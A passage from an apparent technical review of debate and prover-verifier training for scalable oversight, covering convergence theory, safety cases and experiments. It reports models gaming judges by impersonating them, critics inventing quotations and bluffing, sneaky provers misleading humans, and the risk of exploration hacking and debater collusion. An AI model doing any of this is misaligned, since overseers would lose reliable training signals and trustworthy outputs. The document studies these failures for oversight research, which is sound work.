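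Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which GPT-3.5, as both debaters and the judge, debated 100 multiple-choice questions about passages that the judge couldn't see. To imitate the random bonuses, they added noise to the scores shown to the debaters and made the debaters sample their words at random. With both changes, the judge chose the right answer more often than in the control debates ($p=0.045$ in a one-tailed test). This is weak evidence for the theory, because the result comes from the best of three variants and no model was learning from one debate to the next.

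### Learning rules that can't always succeed

Outside zero-sum games, simple learning rules have general limits. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a rule *uncoupled* if each player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. A player may still see what the others do and know its own payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to equilibrium, even in games that have only one equilibrium.

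One proof uses a game with three players in a circle. Each player picks one of two options and wants to pick differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses each option half the time.

1. Suppose some uncoupled rule always converges. At an equilibrium, it must leave every player where they are.
2. Change player 3's payoffs slightly, so that in the new equilibrium player 1 picks the first option 51% of the time and the others still pick it 50% of the time. The rule must now leave player 1 at 51%.
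3. Player 1's adjustments don't depend on player 3's payoffs. So in the original game too, player 1 stays at 51% when the others are at 50%.
4. Nothing therefore pulls player 1 directly back to 50% after a small push, and the same is true of the other two.
5. For all small disturbances to die out, the three players' tendencies to correct themselves would have to add up to a positive amount. They add up to zero, so some small disturbance must grow.

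Two-player zero-sum games are exempt, because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows the opponent's. Prover-verifier games aren't zero-sum, so they aren't exempt, although learning may still converge in a particular game. A developer who trains both models knows both reward functions, so they can use a learning rule that isn't uncoupled.

Randomness and memory also help. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can always reach a pure-strategy equilibrium if one exists. But they find it by random search, which would take far too long among $2^{1000}$ messages.

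Milionis and colleagues drop the requirement that learning rules be uncoupled and still find a game in which no rule is guaranteed to reach equilibrium. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria: Top-Left, Top-Right, Middle-Right, Middle-Centre, Bottom-Centre and Bottom-Left. Each shares a row or column with the next, and the last shares one with the first. The mixtures between neighbouring cells are also equilibria, so the equilibria form a six-sided loop.

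Milionis and colleagues consider continuous, deterministic rules that never move players away from an equilibrium. They count a rule as converging if some quantity keeps falling until the players reach an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other. No such rule converges in this game, because it would have to shrink the set of all strategy pairs, which has no holes, onto the loop of equilibria, which surrounds one. This is impossible, like shrinking a rubber sheet onto its own rim without tearing it.

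This definition of convergence is demanding. Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule that leads players from every starting point to some equilibrium on the loop, but it does not meet their definition because a tiny disturbance at one equilibrium can send the players along a long path to another, and further disturbances can bring them back to where they began.

The loop also depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost any small change to the payoffs would break. For games without such ties, Milionis and colleagues give a convergent rule in which players choose one equilibrium and move straight toward it. But the players must first compute that equilibrium, which is PPAD-complete. If the rule must also keep players' strategies fixed at every *approximate* equilibrium, convergence is again impossible for a range of similar games without exact ties. None of these results covers random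 rules, so they don't apply directly to language models, which learn from randomly sampled debates.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives a more positive result for models that adapt to an opponent during repeated play without any change to their weights. It proves that, under certain assumptions, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The agents must update their beliefs about the opponent by Bayes' rule, and must give the opponent's true strategy some weight from the start. The theorem excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, but a zero-sum debate qualifies if at least one side can secure the value of the game without randomising, as honest Alice can in the checking game. However, the assumption about beliefs is strong when an opponent may use arguments that the agent has never considered.

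### Two-speed updates

The theorem for prover-estimator debate calls for a Stackelberg equilibrium, with Alice as the leader. In ordinary gradient training, Alice treats Bob's current strategy as fixed. A leader should also take into account how he will respond. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, add a term for this to the leader's gradient. If $a$ and $b$ are Alice's and Bob's weights, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ their payoffs, she follows

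$$\frac{\partial u_A}{\partial a}+\frac{\partial u_A}{\partial b}\,\frac{db}{da},\qquad\text{where}\quad \frac{db}{da}=-\Big(\frac{\partial^2u_B}{\partial b^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2u_B}{\partial b\,\partial a}.$$

The factor $db/da$ estimates how Bob's best reply shifts when Alice changes slightly. Bob follows his ordinary gradient but with a higher learning rate, so he stays close to his best reply while she moves slowly.

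The formula fails in the checking game because it divides by the second derivative of Bob's payoff with respect to $q$. His payoff is $pq$, which is linear in $q$, so that derivative is zero. Fiez and colleagues suggest adding a small term to fix such cases. Suppose Bob's payoff becomes $pq-q^2$, which makes $q=p/2$ his best reply. If Alice always lies and Bob is never alert, her ordinary gradient is $-q=0$, so she has no reason to change. When her gradient also accounts for Bob's best reply, it is $-q-p/2=-0.5$, so she starts to lie less before Bob changes.

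The second derivative is a matrix with one row and one column for each of Bob's weights. A billion weights would give $10^{18}$ entries, so large models would need an approximation. Leaving out the extra term and training Bob faster than Alice takes less compute. Fiez and colleagues cite a result that, as the difference in speed grows without limit, the stable points of this simpler method are also local Stackelberg equilibria. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend a rough version of this method, updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

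The convergence theorems assume that training starts close enough to the equilibrium, and a developer can't easily tell how close is close enough. Fiez and colleagues prove convergence from every starting point only by assuming that the idealised, continuous version of the process is stable everywhere, which is nearly the conclusion itself.

The equilibrium may also be only local. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish a global equilibrium from a local one, in which no player can do better by switching to another strategy within a limited region. Suppose Bob has learned to check arithmetic but not to question Alice's sources. If every small change to his weights makes him worse at arithmetic and no better with sources, he is at a local optimum. He and Alice can then be at a local equilibrium in which she invents sources. The soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate doesn't cover this case,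 because it compares Bob's strategy with the best one in the whole strategy set, even if nobody knows how to build a Bob that plays it.

### What a dominant strategy changes

If honesty is dominant for Alice, her best reply doesn't depend on Bob's strategy, but she still has to find it. Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 for the prime factors of a large number and 0 for anything else. Answering with the factors is dominant, and the judge can check them by multiplying. But a model that can't factor the number and guesses instead will get 0 every time, so it can't learn from the reward which guesses were closer. Similarly, proving that honesty is dominant in debate doesn't make the correct answers easier to find.

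A player may also have no gradient toward a weakly dominant strategy. In Milionis and colleagues' game, Top is weakly dominant for the row player and Left for the column player, and each earns 1 when both play them. But every row earns 0 against Centre and every column earns 0 against Middle, so if the players start at Middle-Centre, both gradients are zero and they can stay there indefinitely. If the column player occasionally tried Left, the row player would start to prefer Top.

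This game is also less of an obstacle for a developer who only wants the players to use their dominant strategies. A rule that always moves them toward Top and Left reaches the (Top, Left) equilibrium from every starting point. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to this rule, because the rule moves players away from the other equilibria.

In the checking game, Alice's gradient with respect to her probability of lying is $-q$, but the gradient that a neural network follows is usually even smaller. A network typically computes a score $\theta$ and converts it into a probability, for example $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Its gradient is then

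$$\frac{du_A}{d\theta}=-q\,p\,(1-p),$$

which is close to zero whenever Alice almost always lies, because she rarely tries being honest. With a learning rate of 1 and exact gradients, going from 99% lying to 50% takes about 110 steps if Bob exposes every lie. If he exposes one lie in 64, it takes about 7,000, and noise in the rewards would make it slower.

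## What training must supply, and what experiments have found

A theorem about honest play tells a developer something about a trained model only if several further premises hold:

1. Some setting of the model's weights plays the honest strategy, or comes close to it.
2. The reward in training equals the payoff in the theorem.
3. The judge is right about the claims it has to decide.
4. Each debater trains against an opponent that is close to its best reply.
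5. The models try winning moves often enough for training to reinforce them.
6. Training ends near a global equilibrium, and not merely at a point where small changes have stopped helping.

A good protocol can make some of these conditions easier to satisfy. In sensitivity-based debate, ordinary software can play Bob, so nobody has to show that Bob's strategy is close to a best reply. But every protocol still needs a capable Alice, a reliable judge and a reward that matches the theorem.

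The premises also affect what an experiment can show. A model too weak to build an argument will fail whatever the payoffs are, so its failure is not evidence about the game's equilibria.

### The equilibrium premise in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI system that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, returns a paper, and the developer then resets the data centre. To argue that a debate-trained system is safe in this role, the developer has to defend four claims:

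1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last claim depends on the error rate. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions between resets and 1% of them are errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much damage as possible, so the developer has to show that about ten such errors aren't enough to sabotage the research. If training stopped far from equilibrium and 10% of actions were errors, the developer would have to show the same for about a hundred.

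Buhl and colleagues divide the claim about reaching equilibrium into three parts. The table lists the evidence they suggest for each part and its main weakness.

| What the developer must show | Suggested evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Some efficient pair of models is near a global equilibrium | A proof in which Bob needs only polynomially more compute than Alice | The models in the proof may still be far too large to build |
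| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable | Both can be true of models that have simply stopped learning |
| The local equilibrium is approximately global | Stackelberg equilibria are easy to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, and the models haven't avoided highly rewarded moves | Debates between language models are far too large to write out, and nobody knows how to rule out avoidance |

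They call the missing assurance about avoided moves "a major gap" and conclude that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques.

### Small models that barely learned

Guan and Hou trained prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob started as copies of the same Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in later ones. Alice began each debate by claiming that a particular answer was correct, and the two exchanged subclaims and probabilities as in the protocol.

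1. When a claim is simple enough, a stronger language model checks it several times, and the majority verdict counts.
2. After each batch of debates, an update to Bob's weights reduces his *Brier score*, the average of $(y-p)^2$. Here $p$ is his probability for a subclaim, and $y$ is 1 if the stronger model considers the subclaim true and 0 if not.
3. After every fifth batch, an update to Alice's weights makes her better-scoring moves more likely. A penalty discourages her from moving far from the starting model.

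Bob's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and his Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Her KL divergence, which measures how much her word probabilities differ from those of the starting model, barely changed. The larger models did no better.

Guan and Hou attribute this to an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that payoffs which favour honesty at equilibrium don't give gradient-based training a usable signal. That could be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Their abstract describes agents that converge to degenerate strategies and exploit Bob's weaknesses. In the experiment, however, Alice hardly moved from her starting point, which means she failed to learn rather than converged to a bad equilibrium.

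There are simpler explanations for that failure. The main experiment ran for at most 100 batches, so Alice had no more than 20 rounds of updates, and the penalty held her back in each of them. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-parameter models, her subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Bob's probabilities were close to 50% at every level, although he could read the passage. The stronger model's labels were also noisy. Guan and Hou list small models and limited compute among their limitations, but elsewhere they describe the failures as structural rather than a result of scale.

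A useful control would be to train the same models on the same questions with a reward for the right answer. If the models didn't learn from that either, the debate payoffs wouldn't be the reason. Guan and Hou describe a baseline of this kind but report a comparison only with untrained debaters.

The Brier score also changes the game, because Bob's payoff is no longer the negative of Alice's. It requires labels for every subclaim, not just the last one, and a developer wouldn't have these when overseeing a system that knows more than the judge. However, direct labels should make Bob's task easier, so his failure to improve suggests that these models, with these labels, couldn't learn to assess subclaims about long passages. The experiment also didn't test the protocol's main purpose, which is to handle long obfuscated arguments, because the debates were too shallow to contain them.

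### Judges under pressure from training

In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a more capable model played both roles and did learn. For the first two rows of the following table, the researchers used the correct answers to their mathematics problems only to measure accuracy.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge reads her solution | 72.6% |
| The judge reads her solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
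| An automatic check against the correct answer | 77.3% |

The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. Apart from penalties for bad formatting and excessive length, these rewards match the payoffs of a zero-sum game.

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small and comes from three runs without Bob and four with him. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that their statistics overstate certainty because they treat several solutions to the same problem as independent.

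The larger difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, Alice didn't develop these habits, and her accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

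Tricks that fool a judge also seem to carry over easily to new problems. Alice's rewards on training problems and new problems were close together when the reward came from the judge, but the gap was much larger when it came from the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect Alice's behaviour on many others.

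Bob didn't play honestly either. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. He quibbled even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, because he got more reward when the judge rejected them. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Letting Alice reply to his critique made the weak judge more reliable, and her accuracy came close to her accuracy with the stronger judge and no reply.

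Kenton and colleagues tolerate some dishonesty from Bob because they plan to deploy only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They mainly care whether Bob's critiques make her answers better, which is a weaker requirement than completeness. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and Bob's bluffs lower these rates to 50% and 10%. An honest Alice can no longer count on winning, but training still favours correct answers because they earn her 0.4 more reward on average than wrong ones.

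Bluffing is dangerous because it works equally well against every solution. When Bob learned to win with long critiques in the early runs, Alice's accuracy collapsed. A word limit prevented this, but it may also keep Bob from explaining a subtle flaw. Rising accuracy doesn't prove that the judge is reliable. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent study by another team in which Alice's accuracy rose even though Bob was fooling the judge with spurious critiques.

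People make different mistakes from AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it didn't improve when they questioned a single adviser who argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance ($p=0.068$). Without training, debate may help only when the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers, as Elasky and colleagues found.

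After the debate, people were still wrong about 42% of the time. If they are wrong equally often whichever side is honest, the honest side wins 58% of debates, and the rewards still favour honesty on average. But the errors may be spread unevenly, and on any subject where most people believe the false side, training would teach the debaters to argue for it. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training but are concerned about systematic ones. Carro and colleagues didn't train their debaters to win, so they couldn't observe whether debaters would learn to exploit such errors.

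*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after the debaters trained through self-play, but found no such gain when a single adviser trained to persuade the judge. This suggests that competition can make training for persuasiveness useful to the judge. The experiment doesn't show whether training makes debaters more honest, because the experimenters assigned each debater an answer to defend.

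### Rewarding accurate criticism

Bob's invented flaws are a problem for any system that rewards criticism. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the flaws in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had already scored the proofs in the initial training set. A verifier could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for made-up reasons, so Shao and colleagues added a *meta-verifier*, which grades the critique itself. If $s$ is the experts' score and $s'$ is the verifier's, the verifier's reward is

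$$R = R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the critique follows the required format, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. A critique that gives the right score but gets a grade of 0 receives no reward.

The average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the grade and part of the training reward, so some of the increase may come from exploiting its mistakes. Better evidence that the whole system worked comes from a proof-writing model that Shao and colleagues trained using the verifier. Mathematicians who graded the model's work judged that it had completely solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2024 Putnam competition.

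Training relied less on human labels as it went on, and in the last two rounds an automated procedure replaced the human graders entirely. For each new proof, the system generates many critiques, and the meta-verifier checks any flaws they report. If it confirms enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it finds no valid flaw, the proof gets a 1. This procedure depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Debate depends on a similar assumption, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

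The verifier gets the highest reward for scoring the proof correctly, whether the proof is good or bad, so this isn't debate. Grading Bob's critiques in a similar way could discourage him from bluffing, but his payoff would no longer be the negative of Alice's. Theorems that assume zero-sum payoffs would then need new proofs, and the grader of critiques would be another judge that the debaters could learn to fool.

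### How strong an opponent Alice needs

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied how much Alice gains from a stronger Bob, without training either of them. For each question, a language model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. The study simulated a stronger Bob by picking the most damaging of several critiques drawn at random. Alice then picked the solution that did best against that Bob.

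This imitates training, which also makes high-scoring messages more likely. If a pool contains $N$ candidates ranked from worst to best, choosing the best of $n$ random draws selects the candidate with rank $r$ with probability

$$\Big(\frac{r}{N}\Big)^{n}-\Big(\frac{r-1}{N}\Big)^{n}.$$

With 50 critiques and 10 draws, Bob uses the most damaging critique about 18% of the time, compared with 2% if he picks one at random.

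When Alice chose solutions to maximize the judge's score without a critique, her accuracy on programming problems fell as her score rose. Adding a critique from Bob prevented this. Choosing the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made no significant difference to her accuracy, so on these problems Bob only had to provide a reasonably competent critique.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that training Bob alongside Alice is essential, because in preliminary runs with a Bob who didn't learn, debate did about as well as having no Bob at all, or worse. The two results may be compatible, since Arcadia Alignment's method can only select from what a model already writes fairly often, while reinforcement learning can gradually teach Alice to exploit whatever a fixed Bob overlooks. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its questions may have been too easy, or the selection too weak,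 for a better Bob to matter. Its main experiment also used only 28 questions and turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money. Without that reasoning, Bob often raised several objections and then withdrew them, which probably made the judge distrust him.

Prover-verifier games provide cleaner evidence about opponents. Anil and colleagues analysed a toy game in which the prover sees a bit that is 0 or 1, and the prover's objective is to make the verifier answer "1". One token proves the bit is 1 and another proves it is 0, and the prover can send a proof only if it is true. It can also send one of several blank tokens at any time. The verifier sees only the token.

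They proved that the two players reach the good protocol if both learn at the same time by gradient descent, with reasonable learning rates and some chance of sending every allowed message at the start. The verifier learns to trust the token that proves a 1, because the bit is always 1 when that token arrives. The prover then gains by sending that token whenever it can. If the prover commits first, gradient descent leads to the flood-the-zone failure, in which the prover sends only blanks. This is one of the few cases where a theorem covers both the equilibrium and the training process, but the game is so small that the prover is almost certain to try the proof.

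Anil and colleagues then trained small networks to find a coloured plus sign in an image. In the two frozen-verifier tests described earlier, the verifier scored 1.0 against a prover that trained further and 0.99 against a direct search for convincing messages. A verifier trained with an always-helpful prover scored 0.0 in both tests. Both verifiers accepted every true claim.

These scores are probably specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Anil and colleagues use that term too, but they label these scores precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. A verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero. So the verifier trained only with a helpful prover seems to have accepted every false claim. Its accuracy during training wouldn't have revealed this, because a verifier can do well by recognising patterns in the prover's messages without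 checking them.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* extended this approach to language models in 2024, using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, a small verifier learned to recognise correct solutions among those written by earlier provers. A larger prover then trained against it in both the helpful and sneaky roles. As the verifiers became harder to fool, people with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

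The same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because its errors grew subtler. So training against a strong opponent improves the verifier, but it also leaves the developer with a model that is good at misleading people. The helpful prover's solutions were easier for people to check than those of a model trained only to get the right answer, but they were less accurate. According to the paper, efficient training is not guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium between neural networks, and the method aims only for an approximate local one.

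### Moves the models never try

Reinforcement learning can reinforce a move only if the model tries it. A model usually misses good moves by chance, but Buhl and colleagues also worry about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, Bob might hold back a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The judge would see an ordinary debate, and Alice's reward would look stable.

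One way to look for missing moves is to estimate how much reward is available. Buhl and colleagues suggest doing this by sampling many responses from a trusted model and keeping the best. Suppose the trusted model's best critique out of 100 defeats Alice in 30% of debates, while Bob, who is supposed to be more capable, defeats her in only 10%. Bob must then be missing winning critiques, deliberately or not. The comparison can't reveal moves that the trusted model can't find either.

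In experiments on this problem, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the debaters' improvement.

Kenton and colleagues also ran a test they describe as relatively mild, in which Alice's prompt instructed her to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as without the instruction. She learned to ignore the prompt because correct solutions won more often. They leave misbehaviour that a model has learned in earlier training to future work. Their account of the project adds that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, so they want to begin debate training with models that aren't yet inclined to collude.

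### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A developer can measure how far two trained models are from equilibrium by replacing one of them with a better opponent. Let $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ be the trained debaters and $u$ Alice's average payoff. The amounts that Alice and Bob could still gain are

$$g_A=\max_A u(A,\hat B)-u(\hat A,\hat B),\qquad g_B=u(\hat A,\hat B)-\min_B u(\hat A,B).$$

Both are zero exactly when the pair is in equilibrium. Nobody can compute the best possible opponent, but the developer can train Bob further against a frozen Alice, or train a new Bob from a different starting point. Any fall in Alice's payoff is then a lower bound on $g_B$. Buhl and colleagues propose a test of this kind, in which little or no fall would be evidence against exploration hacking. The evidence would be stronger with a new Bob, because a Bob who already avoids certain arguments might keep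 avoiding them in further training.

None of these debate studies reports this test with the debate reward. Among the prover-verifier studies, Anil and colleagues come closest by retraining the prover against a frozen verifier, but they use only small networks and artificial tasks. The attacks on later verifiers in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* show that the verifiers became harder to fool, but not how much a prover could still gain.

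Kenton and colleagues used a less demanding substitute. A steady win rate doesn't show that learning has stopped, because both debaters may be improving at the same pace. They therefore paired each version of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, 5% of the run apart. Later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and later versions of Bob did better against the same Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

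This is consistent with a local equilibrium, but also with two models that have stopped learning for other reasons. Neighbouring versions of Bob probably miss the same things, so playing them against Alice can't show what a less similar version might find.

Another of their experiments suggests that Bob could have done better. They trained him on solutions from a frozen Alice, using the correct answers as labels. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when he was rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. So the difficulty apparently lay in getting the judge to recognise errors as well as in finding them. Because the rewards used these labels, the experiment doesn't measure $g_B$ in the debate game.

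The full test would take a lot of compute, since each new opponent needs its own training run. It can also require very precise measurements. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, the theorem allowed a gap of at most 0.00125 on each side, so a measured gap of 0.01 would be too large.

A gap can also be ambiguous when the judge is easy to fool. Suppose Alice is right on 75% of problems, and the judge accepts 90% of her correct answers and 40% of her wrong ones, which gives her an average payoff of 0.775. One new Bob exposes more of her errors, so the judge accepts only 10% of her wrong answers. Another new Bob bluffs better, so the judge accepts only 80% of her correct ones. Alice's payoff falls to 0.70 in both cases, but training her against the first Bob would strengthen her incentive to be right, while training her against the second would weaken it. The developer needs some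 problems with known answers to tell the two cases apart.
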